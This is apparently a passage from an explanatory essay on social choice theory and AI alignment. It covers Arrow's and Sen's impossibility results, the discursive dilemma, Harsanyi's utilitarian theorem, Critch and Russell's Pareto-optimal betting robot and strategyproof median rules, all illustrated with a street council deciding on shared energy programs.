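|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

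The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. *Instant runoff* eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. *Ranked pairs* starts from the three majorities, which form a cycle, and drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, so B comes first. Once they have a way to break ties, all three rules meet or nearly meet the other four of Arrow's conditions, and each picks a different winner.

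Without independence, the list of options can also change the result. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. When somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. A council could cause a similar split by listing two versions of the same wind park. Some voting rules resist the effect of such near-copies, but the Borda count resists it poorly. Voters can also gain under the Borda count by insincerely ranking a strong rival last, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under nearly every voting rule.

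Independence was arguably never worth insisting on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds surprisingly few attempts to justify it, and Marc Fleurbaey has shown that it excludes a common idea of fairness, that a division should be *envy-free*, meaning nobody would rather have somebody else's share. Checking whether a division of the cheap hours between Anke and Bouke is envy-free requires knowing whether either would prefer to swap, but independence rules out using that information because the swapped division counts as an irrelevant alternative.

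Another way out is to collect more than rankings. Suppose the three groups grade each value from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (essential), in line with their rankings.

| | Safety | Privacy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Homeowners | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Shopkeepers | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Median grade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Ranking the values by their median grades puts safety first and efficiency last. With an odd number of people, median grading meets all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But it can override a majority, as it does here, where two of the three groups prefer efficiency to safety. The grades must also mean roughly the same thing to everybody. If people can have very different thresholds for a 3, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

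The weights and interpretation matrices of a value system also contain more than rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not rule out averaging them in a council. But the average makes sense only if a weight of 0.6 for landscape means the same for Anke as for Bouke. Amartya Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people. Harsanyi's theorem, a classic argument for adding up utilities, starts from strengths of this kind.

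Weakening social ordering is less promising. One could require transitivity only for strict preferences, so that safety could tie with privacy, and privacy with efficiency, while safety ranked above efficiency. Allan Gibbard showed that this adds only oligarchies, rules under which a fixed group's shared preference prevails whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference that goes against their own. If everybody belongs to the oligarchy, nobody has more power than anyone else, but the street's three values all tie.

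### Sen's liberal paradox

Arrow's conditions do not protect private matters, where a person's own preference should prevail. Sen showed in 1970 that protecting even a few such matters can conflict with unanimity.

Suppose the street's system has one recorder that can track a home's electricity use minute by minute and suggest savings. It could go in Anke's home, in Bouke's, or in neither. Anke dislikes recording and prefers neither. If somebody must have the recorder, she would rather have it herself, because Bouke is careless with his data. Bouke likes the idea and thinks Anke wastes power, so his first choice is her home, his second is his own, and his last is neither.

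| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anke | Neither | Anke's home | Bouke's home |
| Bouke | Anke's home | Bouke's home | Neither |

The system's rules let each household decide whether to have the recorder in its own home. They also forbid choosing an option if everybody prefers another. Anke would rather have the recorder in neither home than in hers, so her right to decide rules out her home. Bouke would rather have it in his home than in neither, so his right rules out placing it in neither home. Both prefer Anke's home to Bouke's, so the second rule excludes Bouke's home, and no option is left.

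Sen's theorem, which *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) states formally, generalises the example. No rule for choosing outcomes can meet all three of these conditions: it works for all possible preferences, it never chooses an option when everybody prefers another, and it gives at least two people a protected pair of options each. A pair is protected if the rule never chooses the option that the person likes less.

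To prove this, let one person's protected pair be *a* and *b*, and another's *c* and *d*. The first ranks the options *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and the second ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Everybody else also prefers *d* to *a* and *b* to *c*, and everybody ranks any further options below these four. The first person's right excludes *b*, the second person's right excludes *d*, and unanimity excludes *a*, *c* and the rest, so no option is left. If the two pairs share one option, the preferences over the recorder give the proof. If the pairs are identical, two people with opposite preferences exclude both options, and unanimity excludes everything else.

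A designer who gives up unanimity can let Anke and Bouke each accept or refuse the recorder. Anke refuses, Bouke accepts, and the recorder goes in his home, although both would prefer it in hers. They could agree that Bouke will give up his claim and Anke will take the recorder, but once he had given up his claim, she would gain by refusing the recorder. If the designer gave up these rights instead, the recorder would go in Anke's home without her consent.

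Restricting the domain is more attractive here than in Arrow's case. The paradox depends on people's preferences about each other's private affairs, so the designer could ask residents only about their own homes. That would exclude Bouke's meddling, but also Anke's possibly sound worry about what happens to his data.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

People can also vote on whether statements are true, which has its own paradox. A council might allow a program to connect to the cable if and only if the program is safe and protects privacy. The three groups assess a new program.

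| | Is it safe? | Does it protect privacy? | May it connect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homeowners | Yes | No | No |
| Shopkeepers | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Everybody accepts the council's rule and applies it correctly. Yet a majority finds that the program meets each requirement, but a majority also finds that it may not connect. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which first attracted attention as a problem for courts with several judges.

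Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with some other rule does not solve the problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two statements, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all three. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It treats all people alike (*anonymity*).
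- Its verdict on a statement depends only on individual verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement (*systematicity*).
- Its verdicts are complete, so that it accepts each statement or its negation, and they are consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The proof is short. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Suppose the number of people is even, and half accept that the program is safe while half accept that it is not. The two statements then have equal support, so the rule has to accept both or neither.

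Suppose the number of people *n* is odd and at least 3. Let (*n* − 1)/2 of them accept that the program is both safe and private, one that it is only safe, one that it is only private, and the rest that it is neither. Then "safe", "private" and "not both" each have exactly (*n* + 1)/2 supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because it means accepting that the program is unsafe, not private, and both safe and private. With three people, this is the case in the table.

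A council can give up systematicity by voting only on the two requirements and deriving the verdict from them. It then has reasons for its decision, but it connects a program that two thirds of residents want to keep out. If the council votes only on the verdict, it keeps the program out but gives up completeness. It then has no collective view on which requirement the program failed, so the manufacturer would not know what to fix.

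Requiring more than two-thirds support would also avoid the contradiction. If "safe", "private" and "not both" each had that much support, at least one person would have to accept all three, which would be inconsistent. But on the street no statement passes this threshold, so the council would decide nothing.

The same problem arises with numbers in the storage plant example, where the median score depended on whether the designer combined values or people first. For a rule that protects people from serious harm, voting on the verdict seems safer in cases like this one, where most people see some reason to refuse. A body that has to justify its refusals would do better to vote on the requirements.

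### What the theorems imply for AI

Mishra applies the results of Arrow and Sen to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers use the comparisons to train it. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically, and that RLHF cannot align a system with everybody's values.

The argument from Arrow is weaker than it looks. Mishra's list of conditions omits unrestricted domain, and the theorem is false without it, as single-peaked preferences show. The theorem is also about whether any rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, not about uniqueness. None does, though many rules meet all but one.

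Mishra illustrates the choice between voting rules with an example in which 30% of evaluators rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality voting selects answer 2, which has the most first places, and majority voting produces no winner because the pairwise majorities form a cycle. Mishra mistakenly reports that plurality voting selects answer 1 and majority voting selects answer 2. Even so, developers can combine the same feedback in different ways and get different models, so Mishra's proposal that they publish their voting rules makes sense.

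Mishra's example for Sen's theorem does not work either. Two evaluators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. The rights Mishra assigns favour 3 over 1 and 2 over 3. The only unanimous preference is also for 3 over 1, so a system can choose statement 2 without violating anything. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees a conflict only for some possible preferences, so it does not imply Mishra's claim that RLHF will misalign a model with every user in some respect. A chatbot can also give different users different answers, much as each household can decide about its own recorder.

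Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, protect individuals less absolutely. They derive procedures that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and illustrate them with examples that include people's preferences about kidney allocation and food donations. This limit allows trade-offs that a veto would forbid, but somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

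Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside on the grounds that AI systems may be able to compare people's preferences and may not need to prevent misreporting. Comparing preferences is indeed a way out, but Arrow's theorem has no condition about misreporting. Eckersley worries more about systems whose decisions affect how many people live and how well, such as those that allocate doctors' time. A result by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius causes trouble even for a system that knows everybody's welfare exactly. It concerns four conditions on a ranking of populations:

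1. Some population of people with equal and very high welfare is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making everybody in a population better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make it worse.
3. If a population consists of a well-off group and a large enough badly-off group, an equal population of the same size is at least as good, even if its welfare is only a little above that of the badly-off group.
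4. If two equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

No complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions. The proof starts with the very happy population from condition 1. Making its members slightly happier and adding a huge group whose lives are barely worth living gives a second population, which is no worse by condition 2. Spreading welfare equally, at a level just above that of the added group, gives a third, which is at least as good as the second by condition 3. Raising everyone's welfare a little gives a fourth, which is better than the third by condition 4. The fourth population is therefore better than the first. But its members' lives are still barely worth living, so condition 1 makes the first at least as good as the fourth, which is a contradiction.

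Such a choice never arises for the street's battery programs, because they do not affect who exists. For systems that do, Eckersley recommends objectives that leave some comparisons open or attach probabilities to them, and proves that one open comparison is not enough. In the street's majority cycle, for example, if only efficiency and safety are left unranked, safety is still above privacy and privacy above efficiency, so transitivity puts safety above efficiency. At least two comparisons in a cycle therefore have to stay open.

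Eckersley suggests that a system facing an open comparison could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. If the system always settles open comparisons by a fixed order, it again has a complete ranking, which nobody has examined.

Arrow's theorem leaves room for an acceptable voting rule that fails one of his conditions. The Borda count, for example, always returns a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It fails only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Some writers take Arrow to have shown much more than he did. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) infers from his theorem that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial at once. This inference holds only if fairness requires independence, and envy-freeness suggests that fairness may require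 giving it up.

Conitzer and colleagues draw the more useful lesson that designers should weaken independence and choose openly among the rules that remain. They propose that AI developers ask several people to rank the same answers, then combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training, because training on mixed data already combines people's rankings in ways that are hard to see. They also question whether conditions meant for elections suit AI. Anonymity, for example, would prevent developers from giving expert evaluators more weight.

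Conitzer and colleagues suggest that in some systems the "voters" could be principles instead of people. Safety, privacy and efficiency would each give a ranking of the system's possible actions. A dictator would be a value that always takes priority, and a designer might well want safety to do so. Susan Hurley doubts that Arrow's theorem applies to moral values, since a value's ranking of the options cannot change as a person's can. A rule for combining values may therefore not need an unrestricted domain.

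AI developers see only a sample of people's preferences, and their models cannot produce every combination of answers. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) adapts Arrow's framework to this situation. If every issue has two possible outcomes and the sample is large enough, choosing the available combination that matches the most sampled votes comes close to the best result for the population. With three or more outcomes per issue and no limits on the combinations, an impossibility like Arrow's holds. When the combinations are limited, Qiu finds that the impossibility depends on whether the outcomes the system can produce still contain a certain cyclic structure.

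Qiu's voting method avoids contradictions but does not resolve the discursive dilemma. It needs a tie-break because three combinations each match five of the groups' nine answers about the new program: "safe, private, connect", "safe, not private, do not connect" and "not safe, private, do not connect".

### Measuring how badly a condition fails

Arrow's theorem implies that every voting rule violates at least one of his axioms, but it doesn't show how often or how badly. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) score rules from 0 to 1 instead of marking them pass or fail. For independence, they remove each candidate in turn, apply the rule again, and count how many pairs of remaining candidates change order. In a 2022 election for a Scottish council ward with five candidates, 2 of the 30 pairs changed order under the Borda count, for a score of 0.93.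 Under the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, 8 changed, for a score of 0.73.

A companion score measures agreement with majorities. It is based on the pair of candidates whose order in the final ranking has the least support among voters. If *M* is the share of voters who agree with that order, the score is 1 when *M* is at least one half and *M*/(1 − *M*) otherwise. In that ward, the Borda count scored 1. The single transferable vote scored 0.44, which means that only about 31% of voters agreed with its order for the least-supported pair. For the street's cycle, every ranking of the three values scores 0.5, so changing the voting rule would not raise the score.

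Across 1,070 Scottish elections, the Borda count had the highest score on both measures more often than the four other rules. Sana and colleagues offer their scores as an answer to Mishra because the scores let designers look for the rule that fails least. The researchers decline to call the scores measures of fairness, because stability and majority agreement can work against proportional representation. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the single transferable vote, which is designed to elect several winners, not to rank all the candidates.

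In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose similar tests for AI systems. They treat a system as a function that takes a request and several stakeholders' stated preferences and returns an output. One condition they adapt is *participation*, under which nobody should end up worse off for having stated their preferences. A tester could run the battery programs for 1,000 simulated evenings, with and without Anke's stated preferences, and count the evenings on which stating them left her worse off.

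Unanimity is harder to test, because nobody can compare an output with every possible alternative. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing it with the output the system produces without any stakeholder preferences. If everybody prefers this second output, consulting stakeholders has made the result worse. They also point out that a system can pass an anonymity test by ignoring everybody's preferences. The results depend heavily on the test cases, and they have not yet tried the tests on a real system.

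Reward models need to be tested for unanimity, even though most voting rules satisfy it automatically. Earlier work had shown that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can reverse a unanimous preference, even after optimal training. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that some more flexible models, including neural networks with one hidden layer, can fail in the same way, and looks at better comparison data as a remedy. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but fits it with a new method, which violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard one, including on data with cycles.

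A designer who uses such scores should also check which households the failures affect. If stating preferences backfires on 3% of evenings, averaged across households, the system passes a 95% threshold. But on a street of 30 households, all the failures could affect the same household, which would then be worse off for stating its preferences on nine evenings out of ten.

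## Adding up utilities, or seeking agreement instead

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used preferences between gambles to measure that strength, and proved that under three premises a society's preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. AI researchers who want to align a system with many people often rely on this result.

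### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the street has a grant for one project and loses the money if it chooses none. Anke wants a charging post for her car, Bouke wants insulation for his old house, and a shared battery would help both. Neither gains anything from the other's favourite project.

*Utility*, in Harsanyi's sense, is a number that describes a person's preferences between gambles, or *lotteries*. Let each resident's utility be 0 for no project and 1 for their favourite. If Anke finds the battery exactly as good as a 70% chance of the charging post and a 30% chance of nothing, its utility for her is 0.7. Bouke finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of insulation and a 40% chance of nothing, so its utility for Bouke is 0.6.

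| | Anke | Bouke |
|---|---|---|
| Charging post | 1 | 0 |
| Insulation | 0 | 1 |
| Shared battery | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| No project | 0 | 0 |

The utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms, listed by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*:

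- *Completeness* and *transitivity*: the preferences rank all lotteries, perhaps with ties, as Arrow required of the collective ranking.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both leaves A's mixture better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Harsanyi's premises are that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society respects unanimity. This last premise is the *Pareto principle*. If everybody finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if somebody also finds it better, society ranks it higher. It follows that society's utility for any outcome *x* can be written as

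*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*),

where *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the individuals' utilities and all the weights are positive.

The grant shows where the sum comes from. Compare two lotteries that the council could hold:

- a 50% chance of the battery and a 50% chance of no project;
- a 35% chance of the charging post, a 30% chance of insulation and a 35% chance of no project.

Both lotteries are worth 0.35 to Anke and 0.30 to Bouke, so by the Pareto principle the council must find them equally good. Let the council's own utility be *a* for the charging post, *b* for insulation, *x* for the battery and 0 for no project. The council also values a lottery by its average utility, so 0.5*x* = 0.35*a* + 0.30*b*, which gives *x* = 0.7*a* + 0.6*b*. This is a weighted sum of Anke's and Bouke's utilities for the battery, with weights *a* and *b*. Once the council has chosen these weights, the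 value of the battery is fixed.

This argument needs outcomes that benefit only Anke or only Bouke. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's own proof relied on the similar assumption that individual outcomes can be freely recombined, though he did not state it until 1992. Later proofs do not need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

The theorem restricts a council less when residents' preferences are more varied. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that if residents' preferences are varied enough, any council preferences that satisfy the axioms are some weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose a third resident, Carla, has a utility of 1 for the battery and 0 for everything else. A council that finds all three projects equally good is then adding up utilities with weights of 1 for Anke, 1 for Bouke and −0.3 for Carla. Only the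 negative weight is objectionable, because it makes the council indifferent between the battery and a coin toss between the other two projects, even though all three residents prefer the battery.

Critics have also questioned whether society's preferences should satisfy the axioms. With equal weights, giving Anke the charging post outright is as good as tossing a coin between her project and Bouke's. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. One reply is that residents value a fair chance in itself, but then their utilities have to cover how the council decides as well as what it decides.

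### Weights and comparisons between people

Any of the three projects can win, depending on the weights. The battery wins if Bouke's weight is between 0.5 and 1.75 times Anke's. Below that range the charging post wins, and above it insulation wins.

With equal weights, the result depends on the scale used for each person's utilities. Anke's preferences stay the same if her utilities run from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, but the charging post would then score 10, the battery 7.6 and insulation 1. Setting everybody's favourite to 1 avoids this only by assuming that the charging post is worth as much to Anke as insulation is to Bouke. If the post saves her a short walk and the insulation keeps him from falling ill every winter, that assumption is wrong. Their gambles can't reveal the error, because each person compares only outcomes for themselves.

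Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society and taking on that person's tastes. But the observer has to know whether it is better to be Anke with a charging post or Bouke with insulation, which is the missing comparison. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that levels of well-being are comparable. If it also makes no moral difference who has which level, everyone's utility can go on the same scale.

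Harsanyi also argued that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if such comparisons make sense, even if they doubt it. For example, a council that chooses the battery acts as if Bouke's weight were at least half of Anke's.

Utilities can still be added under weaker premises. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves a version of the result that doesn't assume continuity, completeness or any comparisons between people. For a finite population, society still ranks lotteries by expected total utility, but each utility may be a matrix of numbers. Some options may also remain unranked, so a machine may not be able to use the totals to choose between them.

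The weights are also the same in every situation, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) emphasises. A council can't make up for Anke's win last year by giving Bouke more weight this year, unless the residents' utilities take last year into account.

### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, and Harsanyi believed his theorem justified this. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up numbers derived from people's choices between gambles, and these numbers need not measure how well off anybody is. John Weymark later formalised the objection.

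Suppose that welfare can be measured independently, and that each resident's utility is the square root of their welfare because both are cautious about risk. The battery's utilities of 0.7 and 0.6 then correspond to 0.49 and 0.36 units of welfare. The battery has the higher total utility (1.3 against 1) but the lower total welfare (0.85 against 1). Adding square roots of welfare gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, as the view called *prioritarianism* recommends. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Harsanyi's theorem needs a further premise to support utilitarianism, but that it does establish that the more cautious people should be with their own welfare, the more priority society should give to the worse off.

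Harsanyi replied that if policy is going to maximise a sum of these utilities anyway, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves gives a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Before decision theory, words like "well-being" may not have referred to any one numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as much better" had no definite meaning. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague quantity precise, rather than confusing two quantities. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she accepts the separate objection that the theorem does not determine the weights.

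Other ways of measuring welfare have assumptions of their own. For example, asking how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health assumes that additional years never become less valuable. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead start with an observer who already adds up welfare when no risk is involved, which gives them an independent sum to compare with Harsanyi's. They conclude that the theorem does bear on utilitarianism. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that John Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not think this feature justifies Harsanyi's interpretation.

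Greaves's defence undermines the claim that there is one true scale, but a designer still has to choose a scale. Residents' attitudes to risk influence which project wins if the council estimates utilities from gambles, but not if it counts hours in a cold house.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi assumed that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events. Without this assumption, even the Pareto principle becomes doubtful.

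Suppose the council offers to let a panel elected next spring choose between the charging post and insulation. Anke is 90% sure the panel will choose the charging post, and Bouke is 90% sure it will choose insulation. Each expects a utility of 0.9 from the panel, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 respectively from the battery, so both vote for the panel.

No single forecast could justify both votes. If the true probability of the charging post is *p*, the panel is better for Anke only if *p* is above 0.7, and better for Bouke only if *p* is below 0.4, so at least one of them is mistaken. With equal weights, the panel has a total expected utility of 1 at any *p*, and the battery has 1.3. A council that uses one forecast and adds up utilities will therefore choose the battery, overriding their unanimous preference for the panel.

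Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Mongin argues that a shared preference does not by itself give society a reason to act. Society must also consider people's reasons for the preference, and if those reasons conflict, the agreement has no force. He distinguishes this from democratic sovereignty, under which a unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate whatever the voters' reasons. A council could therefore be right to act on a unanimous vote for the panel, while a program that only inferred the same preferences from residents' behaviour would lack that justification.

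Anyone who accepts Mongin's argument needs a forecast for society. One option is a weighted average of people's probabilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) connects this option to a weaker version of the Pareto principle. With equal weights, the average of Anke's and Bouke's forecasts is 50%. At that probability, the panel is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the battery is better for both.

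### A machine that settles bets

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the Pareto principle and ask what a machine must do to satisfy it. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing the cake's colour. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

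A robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights can't follow this plan, because it makes the same choice whatever the colour. It gives everything to Bob if Alice's share of the weight is below one third, splits the cake if her share is between one third and two thirds, and gives everything to Alice if her share is higher.

Critch and Russell prove that a plan is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other plan is better for one party without being worse for another, only if the robot chooses each action to maximise

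*w*₁ · P₁(*o*) · E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ · P₂(*o*) · E₂[*U*₂]

for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Here P₁(*o*) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, and E₁[*U*₁] is her expected utility from the action according to her own updated beliefs. The other two terms are the same for Bob. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, the weights are now in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the parties share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

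The proof treats the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin toss. The toss picks Alice or Bob, and the world then works as that person believes and only that person's utility counts. A plan is Pareto-optimal if, for some bias of the coin, it is the best plan for this combined world. As the robot makes observations, it revises the probability that the coin landed on each side, as in ordinary statistical inference.

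A machine of this kind could soon serve one party almost exclusively. If Alice and Bob made three separate predictions with the same confidence and she was right every time, her weight relative to his would grow by a factor of 9³ = 729. Bob would then have a strong reason to withdraw, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the parties still uphold it after the bets are settled. On the shared cable, a grid company with professional forecasters would probably gain influence relative to the households.

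Mongin's objection applies here too. At any probability that both could accept, the betting plan lowers the total from 40 to 30, and at most one of them gains from it. But Critch and Russell have a good reason to respect people's own forecasts. They want rival nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones, and each nation will use its own beliefs to compare sharing with racing. If a designer overrides those beliefs, the nations may refuse to sign the plan, even if it is better.

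### The case against aggregation as the goal

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. They begin with problems in combining people's answers and ratings. Most users might say they would enjoy a program that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers could give a fair estimate of users' enjoyment, but it ignores the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. If most of the people who rate a system's outputs for harm don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, weighting all ratings equally will train the system to cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. A utilitarian can accept all this, since the rule for combining ratings need not be the standard for judging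 the results.

They also doubt that a single system could infer everyone's preferences and then plan production for the whole world, as it would have to. Economists have long considered this problem a weakness of central planning. No developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have immense power. These arguments are strong against one planner for humanity but weaker against a municipality that adds up residents' scores for six energy options, which a spreadsheet can do.

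The deepest objection is to Harsanyi's premises. Some choices are hard because a person's values can't be compared with each other, so even one person's preferences may be incomplete. Comparisons between people also need a moral justification that utility theory doesn't supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a rational agent need not satisfy utility theory's axioms.

They propose aligning each system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people affected. Cars would follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants would help their users without endangering others. This approach is *contractualist*, meaning that the standards get their authority from fair agreement. Self-interested parties can accept the standards because they benefit from them, and a machine has to learn only a limited set of constraints instead of everybody's preferences. One demanding version,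 associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires that nobody could reasonably reject a standard.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel also looks for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. Even someone who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He considers three ways of choosing principles.

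People with different moral outlooks may support the same principle for different reasons, which John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for such a consensus. Some people support them because they consider life sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. Mongin's objection has less force here, since these reasons can all be sound. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they leave many choices open. Agreement may also be shallow. A survey of 84 documents on AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what those principles mean. Few of the documents came from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia.

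Rawls also proposed choosing principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing one's own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off most. Harsanyi's observer is in much the same position but reaches a different conclusion, because the veil removes bias without determining how much risk to accept. Suppose a fourth project gave Anke a utility of 1 and Bouke 0.4. Harsanyi's observer, with an equal chance of being either, would prefer it to the battery because its average utility is higher, at 0.7 compared with 0.65. Someone who wanted the worse-off person to do as well as possible, as Rawls recommends, would choose the battery, which gives that person 0.6 instead of 0.4.

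The remaining approach is a democratic one, in which people could discuss and vote on a "constitution" for AI. This would give its principles a legitimacy that hypothetical agreement lacks. Somebody would still have to decide who votes and by what method, and Gabriel admits that the paradoxes of voting may arise again.

### What happens without an agreement

A defender of aggregation can reply that people who negotiate also weigh claims against one another, though less openly. If Anke and Bouke agree on the battery, they make the same choice as a council that gave Bouke's utility between 0.5 and 1.75 times the weight of Anke's. More generally, by Critch and Russell's argument, when people share the same beliefs and can use lotteries, every Pareto-optimal agreement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

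Contractualists can accept the mathematics but deny that it matters. Nobody had to propose or accept those weights, and the agreement binds Anke and Bouke because they consented to it. Contractualists still have to compare people's losses, such as Bouke's and Anke's, to decide whether Bouke can reasonably reject the charging post. But they can compare the strongest individual complaints without adding up the small ones, which would protect the neighbour with the dialysis machine.

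The reply is harder to answer when applied to the default, meaning what happens if people don't agree. If the street loses the grant, both residents gain from accepting the battery. If a coin toss decides between their favourites, each has an expected utility of 0.5, and the battery is still better for both. But if the money goes to the charging post unless both agree on something else, Anke has no reason to accept the battery. The residents and their preferences are the same in all three cases, so Anke's power comes from the default.

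Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could use the norms people would hypothetically agree on, but predicting that agreement requires much the same estimates of preferences and bargaining power as aggregation does. They also suggest that people who can't agree could each run a separate system, as long as these do little harm to others. On the shared cable, however, running separate systems causes the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that disagreement is more dangerous in such cases, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimum standards. They also argue, plausibly, that people will agree on a few norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everybody's preferences. Even so, a council that asks residents to negotiate a rule for the cable has to set a default first, and anyone who prefers that default to the likely compromise can wait instead of negotiating.

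## When people misreport their values

People who expect a collective decision to affect them may not report their values honestly. Suppose three residents would like the street's battery programs to weight privacy at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, and each wants the collective weight to be as close as possible to their own. The third resident considers reporting 1.0 instead of 0.6.

| Rule | All three are honest | The third reports 1.0 |
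|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exaggerating moves the mean closer to 0.6 and the midpoint exactly to 0.6, but doesn't change the median. The third resident could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move it further from the result they want. The first resident could move it only by reporting more than 0.5, which would also backfire, and the second already has their ideal result. The median is therefore *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. This holds whenever preferences are single-peaked.

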